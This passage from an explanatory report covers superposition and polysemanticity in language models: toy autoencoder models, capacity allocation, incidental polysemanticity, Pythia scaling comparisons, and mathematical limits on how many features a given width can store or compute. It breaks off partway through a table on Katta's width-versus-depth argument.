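# How superposition in language models changes with width and scale

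## What superposition is and what grows when a model grows

Superposition is the representation of more concepts in a neural network than the network has neurons or dimensions. A language model turns text into lists of numbers. The length of these lists, which is their number of dimensions, is fixed by design and ranges from a few hundred in small models to many thousands in large ones. The properties of text that help predict the next word, from the language of a document to the name of a minor politician, seem to outnumber the dimensions. Superposition is the leading explanation of how a model can still represent them, with concepts sharing dimensions and some confusion between them as a result. Much of the current theory goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks on artificial data so that they knew every concept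 in advance.

Whether larger models use more or less superposition matters in practice to anyone who tries to work out what a model computes by inspecting its neurons. Large models would be easier to interpret than small ones if growth gave each concept its own neuron, but they could be harder to interpret if growth mostly added more concepts.

### Features, neurons and the residual stream

Researchers usually call such a concept a feature, meaning a property of the input that a model represents, such as "this text is French". They have not agreed on a formal definition. Elhage and colleagues considered calling any function of the input a feature, but that would make "cat plus car" as much a feature as "cat". They also considered counting only properties that humans understand, but that would exclude anything a model picks up that people have not noticed yet. While writing, they thought of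 a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular. It is also awkward for questions about scale, because it assumes that growth eventually gives every feature its own neuron. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) settle for a property of the input that most humans would recognise.

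The models in this report are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector, a list of numbers, at each token position. This vector is called the residual stream. Each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back. The number of entries in the vector is the model's width, written m.

Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. The MLP multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers. It then passes each number through a nonlinear function that flattens negative values towards zero, and multiplies the result by another matrix to get back to width m. A neuron is one entry of the longer list after the nonlinear step.

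That nonlinear step is the reason to look at single neurons at all. In the residual stream, by contrast, we can apply the same rotation to every vector and adjust the weights that write to and read from the stream to match, and the model will compute exactly what it did before. No set of axes is special in this picture of the architecture, so there is no reason to expect a single coordinate of the stream to mean anything.

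Rotating neuron activations, by contrast, can change what the model computes. Suppose two neurons receive the values 1 and −1, and the nonlinear function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is (1, 0). If we rotate the pair by 45 degrees before the ReLU, it becomes (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The computation therefore depends on the neuron axes, and features that lie along different axes pass through the nonlinearity without interfering with each other. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. This encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

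The argument shows only that individual coordinates of the residual stream need not be meaningful. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) report in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that these coordinates do have some special significance in practice. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales its updates separately for each dimension.

### Three features in two dimensions

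Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, give an example small enough to do by hand. Draw three features as arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

- A points to (1, 0)
- B points to (−0.5, 0.87)
- C points to (−0.5, −0.87)

An input is stored as a point, which is the sum of the arrows of the features present. A feature is read back by taking the dot product of that point with the feature's arrow (multiplying entry by entry and summing), then replacing a negative result with zero.

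If only A is present, the stored point is (1, 0). Reading A gives 1. Reading B or C gives −0.5, which the ReLU sets to zero, so recovery is exact in this case. The −0.5 is interference, the error one feature causes in reading another because their directions overlap. If A and B are both present, the stored point is (0.5, 0.87) and each reads as 0.5, so the right features are recovered at half strength. If all three are present, the arrows cancel to (0, 0), which is also the stored point for an input with none of them, so no decoder can tell those two inputs apart.

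Whether storing three features in two dimensions helps a network depends on how often the features occur together. If each is present on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then about 99% of the inputs that contain any of them contain exactly one, and the network recovers that feature perfectly. If each were present on half of all inputs, only 43% would contain exactly one, and the network might do better to drop a feature and keep the other two at right angles. Theories of superposition therefore rely heavily on sparsity, meaning that any given feature is absent most of the time.

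*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) defines a feature's capacity as roughly the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself. The capacities of all the features cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions. In the triangle, three features share two dimensions equally, so each has a capacity of two-thirds.

### Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition

A neuron is monosemantic, or dedicated, if it responds to only one feature, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. If the two axes of the plane above were neurons, the horizontal one would respond to A, B and C, and the vertical one to B and C. Rotating the triangle would not make both neurons monosemantic, because there are three directions and only two axes. Gurnee and colleagues generalize this with a pigeonhole argument. If a layer of n neurons responds to many more than n features,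 its neurons must on average respond to more than one each, so superposition among neurons implies polysemantic neurons.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features each lie along their own neuron axis and both are rotated together by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features. The features are still at right angles, so they don't interfere with each other, and reversing the rotation recovers both. Shi and colleagues point out that polysemanticity depends on the choice of coordinates, while superposition depends on the angles between the features. They also describe networks with more than enough neurons to represent their features separately, in which the random starting weights put several features on the same neuron and training leaves them there.

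Calling the inputs that activate a neuron "unrelated" is also a human judgement. A neuron that fires on knives, forks and spoons could be described as a cutlery neuron, and Gurnee and colleagues would call it faceted. One that fires on dice and poetry is polysemantic. They concede that the line between the two is currently subjective.

This makes superposition much harder to demonstrate than polysemanticity. Examining one neuron can show that it is polysemantic, but showing superposition conclusively requires finding more features than there are neurons, and no full list of features exists for any large language model. Gurnee and colleagues instead argue that superposition is plausible because GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, has about 5 million neurons and probably has some information about more than 5 million people. That seems likely, but it is an estimate, and nobody has counted them.

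### What changes between a small model and a large one

Much of the evidence on scale comes from Pythia, a family of language models that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues released for comparisons across scale (*Pythia*, 2023). Each MLP layer in a Pythia model has four neurons for every dimension of the residual stream, so the whole model has N = 4 × width × layers neurons.

| Model | Layers | Width (m) | Neurons in the whole model (N) |
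|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 6 | 512 | 12,288 |
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 768 | 36,864 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 98,304 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 131,072 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 196,608 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 327,680 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 524,288 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5,120 | 737,280 |

From the 70M model to the 6.9B model, the number of parameters grows by a factor of about 100, width by 8, the number of layers by a little over 5, and the number of neurons by about 43. Because width, depth and neuron count increase together, we can't isolate the effect of width from a trend across the whole family.

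A few pairs of neighbouring sizes are more informative. From 410M to 1B, the width doubles while the number of layers falls from 24 to 16. From 1B to 1.4B, the width stays at 2,048 while the number of layers returns to 24, which raises the neuron count by half. From 2.8B to 6.9B, the number of layers stays at 32 while the width grows by 60%. This last pair is the closest the family has to a clean test of width, but the attention heads also get larger, the learning rate drops, and the comparison covers only two sizes.

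Training data is better controlled. Biderman and colleagues trained every model on the same 300 billion or so tokens, in the same order. But that is roughly 4,300 tokens per parameter for the 70M model and 43 for the 6.9B model, so some differences between them could reflect how much each was trained relative to its size.

### Number, share and density

"Do larger models have more dedicated neurons?" sounds like a single question, but people who ask it may have any of three quantities in mind. Write D for the number of dedicated neurons and F for the number of features that the model represents. One can ask whether D rises, whether the share D/N rises, or whether the packing density F/N rises. These can all go different ways. Here is an invented example:

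| | Neurons | Dedicated neurons | Share dedicated | Features | Features per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 2,000 | 2 |
| Large model | 10,000 | 400 | 4% | 50,000 | 5 |

The large model has four times as many dedicated neurons as the small one, but they make up only 4% of its neurons, down from 10%. A researcher who searches for dedicated neurons may therefore conclude that scale makes models cleaner, while one who samples neurons at random may conclude the opposite, and neither has made a mistake. The shared neurons are also more crowded in the large model: 9,600 of them hold 49,600 features, about 5 each, compared with 900 holding 1,900 in the small model, about 2 each.

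The number of dedicated neurons could plausibly rise with model size while their share falls. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) counted neurons whose activity recurs across separately trained language models, which is a rough proxy for being dedicated. In model families where width and depth both vary, the count grew roughly as N to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, where N is the total number of neurons. At that rate, a model with ten times as many neurons has three to five times as many recurring neurons, and their share falls to between a third and a half of what it was. The count does not measure density.

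Density has complications of its own. The features could be sharing neurons or sharing dimensions of the residual stream, and F/N and F/m need not move together. Gurnee and colleagues treat these as different kinds of superposition, since neurons have to compute features, while the stream only has to store them until a later layer reads them. Suppose F grew 20 times between Pythia 70M and 6.9B. Features per neuron would fall by about half, because N grew 43 times, and features per dimension of the stream would rise two and a half times, because m grew only 8 times. (The stream need not carry every feature at every layer, so F/m overstates the crowding at any one point.)

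Density also depends on what counts as stored. Shi and colleagues define a version called the packing degree, which counts only features that a specified decoder can recover to within a specified error. Two rare features that point in opposite directions along one dimension give a density of 2 if the decoder includes a ReLU, but neither counts if the decoder must be linear and the permitted error is small.

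### Does the number of features stay fixed?

The disagreement about density is about how F, the number of represented features, changes as the model grows. If F stays the same, density falls. For example, if the large model used its 10,000 neurons to represent only the small model's 2,000 features, it would have five neurons per feature and would no longer need superposition, although superposition might persist. If F grows in proportion to N, density stays constant. If F grows faster than N, density rises even as the number of dedicated neurons increases.

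Published work has taken both sides on whether the number of features grows with the model, largely by assumption. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) fix the number of features in their toy model and vary its width. In real language models they treat tokens as the features, and widening a model does not enlarge its vocabulary. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 98 tokens per dimension at a width of 512 and about 12 at a width of 4,096, so the token directions can spread out. Dravid and colleagues, in the mathematical model that accompanies their counts, assume that the number of represented features always exceeds N and grows at least in proportion to it, so density stays above one at every size.

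Both assumptions could hold for the same network. The token vocabulary is fixed, but internet text contains an almost endless supply of names, phrases and obscure facts, and a larger model may learn more of them. As the model grows, each token could therefore get more room while each fact gets less.

Feature splitting makes features even harder to count. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that where a small model has one feature for all-caps text, a larger one may have separate features for abbreviations, constants in code and people shouting online. The definition of a feature determines whether F has increased or the larger model has only described the same thing more finely.

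## What toy models predict when width increases

Toy networks avoid the counting problem because the experimenter decides how many features exist and how much each one matters. Researchers can therefore work out what extra width should do before measuring any language model. The networks in this section have one hidden layer and only its size changes, so the predictions apply to width or neuron count, not depth.

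### A network that has to compress its input

The toy network of Elhage and colleagues is an autoencoder, which means that it squeezes its input through a narrow layer and then tries to reproduce it. The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A weight matrix W turns the n numbers into m numbers, with m smaller than n:

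h = Wx

Column Wᵢ of the matrix is the direction that stores feature i. The same matrix, transposed, reads the features back:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here b is a list of learned offsets. A negative offset can cancel small amounts of interference before they reach the output. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance Iᵢ:

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Importance represents how much a feature would help a real model predict text. Sparsity determines how often two features are active at the same time and interfere with each other.

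Without the ReLU, the network does not use superposition. It stores the m most important features at right angles and drops the rest, however sparse they are. With the ReLU, negative interference causes no error when only one feature is present, as in the triangle of the previous section. Elhage and colleagues show the effect with five features in two dimensions. When every feature is always present, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stores the top four as two opposite pairs and drops the fifth. At 90%, it stores all five as a pentagon. In a larger run with 20 features and five dimensions, the less important features began sharing dimensions first and the most important ones last.

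### When a feature gets a dimension of its own

The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension, and the costs are easy to compute by hand if each feature is either on (1) or off (0). Let each be on with probability p, independently. Feature 1 has importance 1 and feature 2 has importance I. Leaving the offsets out, the network has three sensible options:

- **Keep only feature 1.** It makes an error whenever feature 2 is on, at an average cost of pI.
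- **Keep only feature 2.** The average cost is p.
- **Store them in opposite directions, W = [1, −1].** If only feature 1 is on, h is 1. If only feature 2 is on, h is −1. The ReLU recovers both cases exactly. If both are on, they cancel to h = 0 and the network reads both as absent, at an average cost of p²(1 + I).

To minimize loss, the network should ignore feature 2 when I is below p/(1 − p), give it the whole dimension when I is above (1 − p)/p, and share the dimension in between. If the features are on 10% of the time, sharing has a lower loss than either alternative for any I between 1/9 and 9. At 1%, the range is 1/99 to 99, and at 50% or more, there is no such range. Shi and colleagues analyze the case with equal importances, in which dropping a feature gives a loss of p and sharing gives a loss of 2p².

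Elhage and colleagues trained networks over a grid of importances and sparsities and found the same three regions, with abrupt boundaries between them. Their features take graded values, so their boundaries are not exactly the ones above. Tom McGrath, a DeepMind researcher who replicated the work, exactly solved the case without offsets and found a fourth solution. When both features are common and important, the network can store them in almost the same direction, which blurs them together.

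### Measuring the share that each feature gets

With more features and dimensions, "shared" covers anything from half a dimension to a sliver. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, by Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, measures the share with a formula for the capacity of feature i:

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The numerator depends on how strongly the network stores the feature. The denominator adds up the squared overlap with every feature, including itself. If Wᵢ is at right angles to all the others, only its own term is nonzero and Cᵢ is 1. For the opposite pair, Wᵢ·Wᵢ is 1 and Wᵢ·Wⱼ is −1, so each feature has capacity 1/(1 + 1), or one half, and the two capacities add up to the one dimension available.

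Capacities sum to at most m, so F represented features have an average capacity of at most m/F, the inverse of the packing density. Shi and colleagues show that the formula for capacity is equivalent to the one Elhage and colleagues had defined earlier for a measure they call dimensionality.

Capacity describes only the geometry. Two features stored in exactly the same direction also have a capacity of one half each, and no decoder could tell them apart.

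### Where the capacity goes

A feature's marginal benefit is the drop in loss from giving it a little more capacity. If feature B has a higher marginal benefit than feature A, moving a little capacity from A to B lowers the loss. At the optimum no such move is left, so all features with partial capacity must have the same marginal benefit. A feature gets a full dimension if its marginal benefit is still above that common level once it has one, and gets no capacity if its marginal benefit is below that level from the start.

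Under this rule, features share dimensions only if returns to capacity diminish. If each increase in a feature's capacity is worth more than the last, fully representing one feature is better than partly representing two, so the network gives whole dimensions to the top m features. In the models that Scherlis and colleagues study, returns diminish when features are sparse and increase when they are dense.

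They solve one case exactly, a network whose neurons square their inputs. Its target is a weighted sum of squared features, Σ vᵢxᵢ², and the weight vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The features are independent and equally sparse. Sparsity enters through the kurtosis κ, a statistic that is large when a feature is usually zero and occasionally far from it. For evenly spread values, κ is 18 if the feature is present on 10% of inputs and 180 if it is present on 1%. As long as κ is above 3, the best allocation depends on a single cutoff λ:

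- Features with vᵢ above λ get a full dimension.
- Features with vᵢ between 2λ/(κ − 1) and λ share, with Cᵢ = ((κ − 1)vᵢ/λ − 2)/(κ − 3).
- Features with vᵢ below 2λ/(κ − 1) get nothing.

The cutoff λ is set so that the capacities add up to m. At κ = 18, features share dimensions if their importance is between about 0.12λ and λ. At κ = 180, the lower limit falls to 0.011λ, so many more features are partly represented when features are rarer.

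A full dimension in this network need not line up with a neuron, because rotating the hidden layer doesn't change the output. The closest equivalent for neurons is an experiment in which Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 ReLU neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. At intermediate sparsity, the most important features mostly had their own neurons, while less important ones shared a few highly polysemantic neurons. At extreme sparsity, every neuron was polysemantic.

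### Widening the network, with and without new features to learn

When the width m grows, the capacities must sum to a larger total, so λ has to fall, and both thresholds fall with it. Some features that shared dimensions get dedicated ones, and some that were ignored get a share. In this model, widening the network never reduces a feature's capacity. Whether superposition recedes depends on how many features are below the lower threshold.

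If the set of features is fixed, a wide enough model gives every feature some capacity. Extra width can then go only to features that are already sharing dimensions. When the width m reaches the number of features n, every feature has capacity 1 and superposition disappears, at least at the optimum.

To model a long tail, suppose that the feature ranked i has importance 1/i, that the list never ends, and that κ = 18. The dedicated features are those with 1/i above λ, so their number is D = 1/λ. The represented features are those with 1/i above 2λ/17, so their number is F = 8.5/λ, which is 8.5 times D for any m. The capacities add up to about 2.43D, which must equal m, so D is about 0.41m and F is about 3.5m at every width. As m grows, the dedicated features extend further down the list, and the packed features that follow them start later and increase in number.

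The table applies the quadratic model to both cases. The importances are 1/i in each, but the fixed set stops at 4,000 features.

| Width (m) | Fixed set: dedicated | Fixed set: sharing | Long tail: dedicated | Long tail: sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 410 | 3,090 | 410 | 3,090 |
| 2,000 | 900 | 3,100 | 820 | 6,180 |
| 4,000 | 4,000 | 0 | 1,650 | 12,370 |

At width 1,000 the two cases are identical, because the network ignores the last 500 or so features of the fixed set anyway. At 2,000 they are still hard to distinguish by counting dedicated features (900 against 820). The packing density separates them clearly: it has dropped to 2 features per dimension in the fixed set and stayed at 3.5 in the long tail. (The counts of sharing features include some with almost no capacity, so a stricter test of what counts as represented would give lower densities.)

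The effect of width also depends on how quickly importance falls off. Suppose it falls exponentially, with each feature 0.9 times as important as the one before it. With the same κ, about 20 features share dimensions at any reasonable width. A network of width 100 would have about 93 dedicated features and one of width 1,000 about 993, with about 20 features sharing the remaining seven dimensions in each. Superposition never disappears in this case, but it becomes a negligible part of the network as width increases. If less important features are also rarer, the band of features that share dimensions should widen as the network reaches them, and density could rise with width. The quadratic model assumes equal sparsity, so it does not cover that case directly, but the way the band depends on κ suggests this result.

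Elhage and colleagues ask whether superposition should vanish with scale, stay a constant fraction of features or increase, and which importance and sparsity curves would lead to each. The quadratic model can produce the first two outcomes, and probably the third with unequal sparsity. Their experiments don't answer the question. They report that a network with 80 features and 20 dimensions looks like a rescaled version of one with 20 features and five dimensions, but they also changed the importance curve from 0.7^i to 0.9^i, which makes importance fall off about 3.4 times more slowly. We would expect this similarity if the list of useful features grows along with the width. The comparison doesn't show what happens when the network gets wider but the list stays the same.

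Even identical features do not give a single answer. With many more identical features than dimensions, doubling the width of the Elhage network doubles the number of features it represents, and each keeps the same share. In the quadratic model every feature is represented from the start, and doubling the width doubles each one's share. The first network uses the new width for new features and the second uses it to relieve the old ones, purely because their losses and activation functions differ. (The variant by Liu, Liu and Gore adds weight decay, which changes how many features the network keeps. It comes up later alongside their measurements.)

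### A test with a fixed set of 512 features

The fixed-set prediction has been easier to test by varying the number of neurons than the width of a stream, because researchers can change the neuron count while holding everything else fixed. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) randomly compressed 512 features into 64 dimensions and trained a layer of neurons to recover them. They varied the number of neurons from 16 to well past 512. They called a neuron monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response across all 512 features, presented one at a time.

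The number of monosemantic neurons rose with the size of the layer, as the fixed-set account predicts. Their share of all neurons peaked when the layer had one neuron per feature, then fell. Some fall is unavoidable if each feature needs only one neuron, although Jermyn and colleagues suspect that longer training would have raised the share in the largest networks. The share of monosemantic neurons can therefore fall as a network grows, even when there are no new features to represent.

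Jermyn and colleagues also steered networks with 1,024 neurons, more than enough for their features, towards monosemantic solutions, but 65 neurons still responded to many features at once. Together these shared neurons computed a rough linear copy of the input. Their number was close to the input dimension: about 33 for 32 dimensions, 65 for 64 and 130 for 128. If transformer layers do something similar, which nobody has shown, a wider residual stream would mean more shared neurons even if every feature had a neuron of its own.

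The number of monosemantic neurons also depends on training, which is harder for the capacity account to explain. At 1,024 neurons, networks that differed only in learning rate reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. Starting the neurons with a strongly negative offset, so that they were initially inactive, reliably made the networks more monosemantic. The capacity rule describes the lowest possible loss, so it doesn't predict which arrangement training will produce when several achieve practically the same loss.

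### Sharing by accident

Lecomte and colleagues describe one way that features can come to share a neuron even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Their paper *Incidental polysemanticity* (2023) became the workshop paper *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024). Their network is an autoencoder much like the Elhage one, with n features and at least as many neurons, N. Each input contains exactly one feature. Training also penalises the size of the hidden activations, which favours solutions where few neurons are active.

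At the start, each feature has a small random weight on every neuron. Training makes these weights grow in proportion to their size, while the penalty shrinks them at the same constant rate. Large weights therefore outgrow small ones, which shrink to zero, until each feature has weight on only one neuron, usually the one where its initial weight was largest.

Any two features have probability 1/N of sharing a favourite neuron, since all N neurons are equally likely. With n features there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of these collisions is n(n − 1)/(2N), or roughly n²/(2N). The reasoning is the same as in the birthday problem, and it assumes only that the starting weights are random and independent.

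What follows depends on the signs of the two weights. If they match, the features interfere, the larger weight wins and the other feature has to settle elsewhere. If they are opposite, the pair looks just like W = [1, −1], and the ReLU at the output removes the interference. Since the features never appear together, nothing in the loss pushes them apart. Half of the collisions should therefore last, which gives about n²/4N polysemantic neurons. For 256 features:

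| | 256 neurons | 4,096 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Expected collisions | 127.5 | 8 |
| Expected polysemantic neurons | 64 | 4 |
| As a share of all neurons | 25% | 0.1% |

Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with 256 features at widths from 256 to 4,096, and the n²/4N estimate was fairly accurate. It needs a little care at the narrow end because the formula counts pairs, so three features most strongly associated with the same neuron make three collisions. If each of 256 features is assigned at random to one of 256 neurons, the expected number of colliding pairs is 127.5, but only about 68 neurons have two or more features. At 4,096 neurons, the two counts are almost the same.

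For a fixed set of features, accidental sharing fades slowly as the network widens. A network would need about 50 million neurons to bring the expected number of collisions among 10,000 features down to one. If the number of features grows in proportion to the number of neurons, accidental sharing doesn't fade, and a constant fraction of neurons stays polysemantic. Like the capacity account, this account depends on how the number of features, F, changes with scale, which is unknown.

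It is less clear how much of this carries over to language models. Real inputs contain many features at once, so two features on the same neuron would sometimes cancel, and separating them could reduce the loss. The toy network's hidden layer is also linear, so one neuron can represent one feature with positive values and another with negative values. A ReLU neuron in an MLP outputs zero for negative values, so the argument that half of the collisions are harmless does not directly apply.

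### What would count against each account

Whatever the tail looks like, the allocation rule predicts that a feature with its own dimension in a narrow model will not have to share one in a wider model, provided the importances stay the same. If many features lost capacity as width increased, with the same training data, that would be evidence against the rule itself. Feature splitting complicates the test because a feature that seems to have lost its dimension may have split into several finer ones.

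The fixed-set account fails if wider models keep representing features that narrower models lack, even after the narrower models represent the whole supposed set. It also fails if the average overlap between a fixed list of feature directions stops falling while m is still well below the number of features. The long-tail account would be weakened if a wider model had more dedicated features but no new shared ones, or if obscure features became dedicated before useful ones.

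These tests are weaker for language models than they sound, because nobody knows the importance curve of the features in text. A falling density fits a curve with a short tail, a constant density fits a power law, and a rising density fits a tail of increasingly rare features. The capacity account can therefore fit almost any trend in density unless someone estimates the importance curve independently of density.

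Incidental polysemanticity is easier to rule out because it depends on the random starting weights. Retraining the same network from different starting weights should put different features together. If the same unrelated features kept sharing a neuron across runs, accident would be a poor explanation. The capacity account suggests some repetition, because Elhage and colleagues found that features which rarely occur together tend to share a dimension, and that pattern comes from the data. The incidental account also predicts that, with a fixed set of features and N at least as large as n, doubling the number of neurons should halve the number of neurons that features share.

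## How many features a given width can hold or compute

Toy models show how training divides a network's width among features, but not how many features could fit with the best possible choice of directions. Several mathematical limits apply to that number, depending on what the features have to do. Doubling the width can double the number of features or square it, depending on which limit applies.

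### Nearly orthogonal directions

A space with m dimensions can hold only m mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more if they are allowed to overlap slightly. The usual reference is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a 1984 result about mapping points into fewer dimensions while nearly preserving the distances between them.

Picking directions at random is enough to see why. Two random directions of length 1 in m dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√m, and the chance that it exceeds ε in size is at most 2e^(−mε²/2). F directions form about F²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap too much is at most F²e^(−mε²/2). While that is below 1, some choice of F directions has no excessive overlap at all. This works for F up to

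F = e^(mε²/4)

With ε = 0.2, the formula guarantees about 28,000 directions at width 1,024 and about 780 million at width 2,048, so doubling the width squares the number. At width 512 it guarantees only 167, which is useless because 512 directions can all be at right angles to each other.

This limit only concerns pairs of directions, but a model stores sums of many directions, and small overlaps add up. Even the triangle in the first section, whose three directions are evenly spread, fails when all three features are present.

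### Recovering features that are active together

The number of features a decoder can recover depends on k, the number active at once. Recording which k of F features are active takes roughly k log₂(F/k) bits. For 10 features out of a million, the exact figure rounds to 178 bits. If each dimension has limited precision, it can hold only a fixed number of bits, so the width must grow in proportion to k log(F/k).

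Theorems from compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements, give the width needed to store F features when at most k are active at once. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) recounts that a width of order k log(F/k) is enough if the decoder searches for the feature values with the smallest total absolute value that fit the stored vector. *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* (2011) proves that no design can use a substantially smaller width if recovery must still work approximately on inputs that are only approximately sparse.

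If k is fixed, F can still grow exponentially with width. But Elhage and colleagues point out that in their toy model each feature has a fixed probability p of being active, so more features means more of them active at once. Then k = pF, and the requirement becomes

m ≥ c · pF · log(1/p)

where c is a constant that the theory doesn't pin down. The number of features now grows only in proportion to the width. If c were 1, a dimension could hold up to about 22 features that are active on 1% of inputs, or 145 that are active on 0.1%, and these figures would be the same at every width.

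Language models probably fall somewhere in between, because the extra features a larger model learns are likely to be rarer. Suppose the feature ranked i is active with probability 1/i. A million features would have only about 14 active at a time, and by the k log(F/k) formula, the number of features F could grow with the width m roughly as e^√m, ignoring constants. That is slower than exponential growth but faster than any power of the width.

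### What a linear readout can recover

The search in compressed sensing is much more powerful than what one layer can do in a single step. A neuron reads the residual stream by taking a dot product, so Garg and colleagues also study what one fixed linear map can recover. The map must recover every feature to within an error ε, whichever k features are active. If no two feature directions overlap by more than ε/k, the interference from k features cannot exceed ε. Random directions meet this condition at a width of order k² log F, and they prove that no linear map can work at a much smaller width. Adding an offset and a nonlinear function to each readout doesn't reduce the required width much.

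The k² comes from the worst case, where all the active features shift a reading in the same direction. On a typical input the errors partly cancel, and their sum grows like √k rather than k. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that a width of order k log F is then enough. For 20 active features out of a million, with errors below 0.5 in 99% of cases, its formula gives about 3,100 dimensions if there is no other noise. With random directions, making every pairwise overlap small enough to keep errors below 0.5 on all inputs would take about 100,000 dimensions.

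Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, find a similar gap for a single ReLU layer, which can identify up to about m/log F active features on random inputs but only about √m in the worst case. Neither result for typical inputs covers features that tend to occur together and point in similar directions, as "Christmas" and "December" might.

### Computing new features

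A layer also has to compute features that were not in its input. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies the logical AND of two features that are each 0 or 1. The simplest design uses one neuron per AND to compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. The paper's alternative connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and keeps the −1, so a neuron is active when at least two of its features are 1. To read the AND of two features, one averages the neurons connected to both.

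For example, if there are 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron has a 5% chance of being connected to each feature, about 25 neurons are connected to both feature A and feature B. When A and B are on, all 25 output 1, so their average is 1. When only A and C are on, about one of the 25 is also connected to C and fires, so the average is about 0.05. The same 10,000 neurons cover all 499,500 pairs of features this way, although the readings will be noisier for some pairs than others.

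In a deep network, errors like that 0.05 feed into the next layer and can grow. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate the computing layers with layers that correct errors in the encoding. The resulting network, with n neurons per layer, can emulate a logic circuit with about n^1.5 gates per layer, ignoring logarithmic factors, on almost all inputs with few active features.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, get closer to n² with a network that computes any chosen list of F pairwise ANDs using about √F · log F neurons per layer. They prove that this width is close to the minimum, mostly by a counting argument. Putting the same F ANDs in different orders gives F! different tasks, so the weights need about F log F bits to specify one. A layer with n inputs and n neurons has n² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits and the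 number of layers is fixed, F can be at most of order n²/log n.

Storing and computing features have very different limits because absent features take up room only in the weights. A feature that is absent from an input takes up no room in the activations, but the weights must still contain the rule for computing it.

The square law limits how many features a network can be set up to compute when the tasks are chosen freely, not the total number it can compute. Hänni and colleagues also construct a layer that takes inputs in superposition and computes the AND of every pair. Its n neurons produce roughly n⁴ outputs, far above the limit. Shi and colleagues explain that the two results don't conflict, because "all pairs" is always the same task, so the weights don't need to specify which pairs to compute. Even a random, untrained layer makes all these ANDs readable if it is wide enough. If "feature"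 means something that training selected, the square law is probably the more relevant limit.

| What the width has to support | What stays fixed | Number of features when width doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Directions with small pairwise overlaps | Permitted overlap | Squared |
| Recovery of sparse features | Number active at once | Roughly squared |
| Recovery of sparse features | Probability that each is active | Doubled |
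| Deep circuits, as built by Hänni and colleagues | Number active at once | About 2.8 times as many |
| Freely chosen ANDs, limit of Adler and Shavit | Layers, bits per weight, two active inputs | About 3.7 times as many (from 4,096 to 8,192) |

The last two rows apply to models in which the number of neurons per layer doubles with the width, as it does in Pythia. The maximum packing density stays constant only in the third row. In the other rows, a wider model could pack more features into each dimension or neuron.

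The computing results are also the furthest from real models, since they cover only on/off features and very sparse inputs. Adler and Shavit's construction needs at least k · 2^k times the resources when k inputs are active, which is a factor of about 20 million for k = 20. Their upper limit still holds, but they haven't shown that a network can approach it with a realistic number of active features.

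### Katta's argument

Most of these limits depend on the width of a layer, while a model's loss depends mainly on its number of parameters. Katta (2024), in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, argues that this makes two claims incompatible:

- Superposition, in which each layer represents sparse features linearly, is a complete theory of how models represent features.
- Features are universal, meaning that two models trained on the same data with equal performance learn identical features.

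The argument compares a model with another that is twice as wide and has a quarter of the layers. A transformer's parameter count is roughly proportional to width² × layers, so the two are the same size. Here it is with the shape of Pythia 410M as model A and an invented total of 2.4 million features:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Layers | 24 | 6 |
| Width² × layers | 25 million | 25 million |
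| Width × layers | 24,576 | 12,288 |
| Features in the whole model | 2.4 million | 2.4 million |
| Features per layer | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Features per dimension | 98 | 195 |

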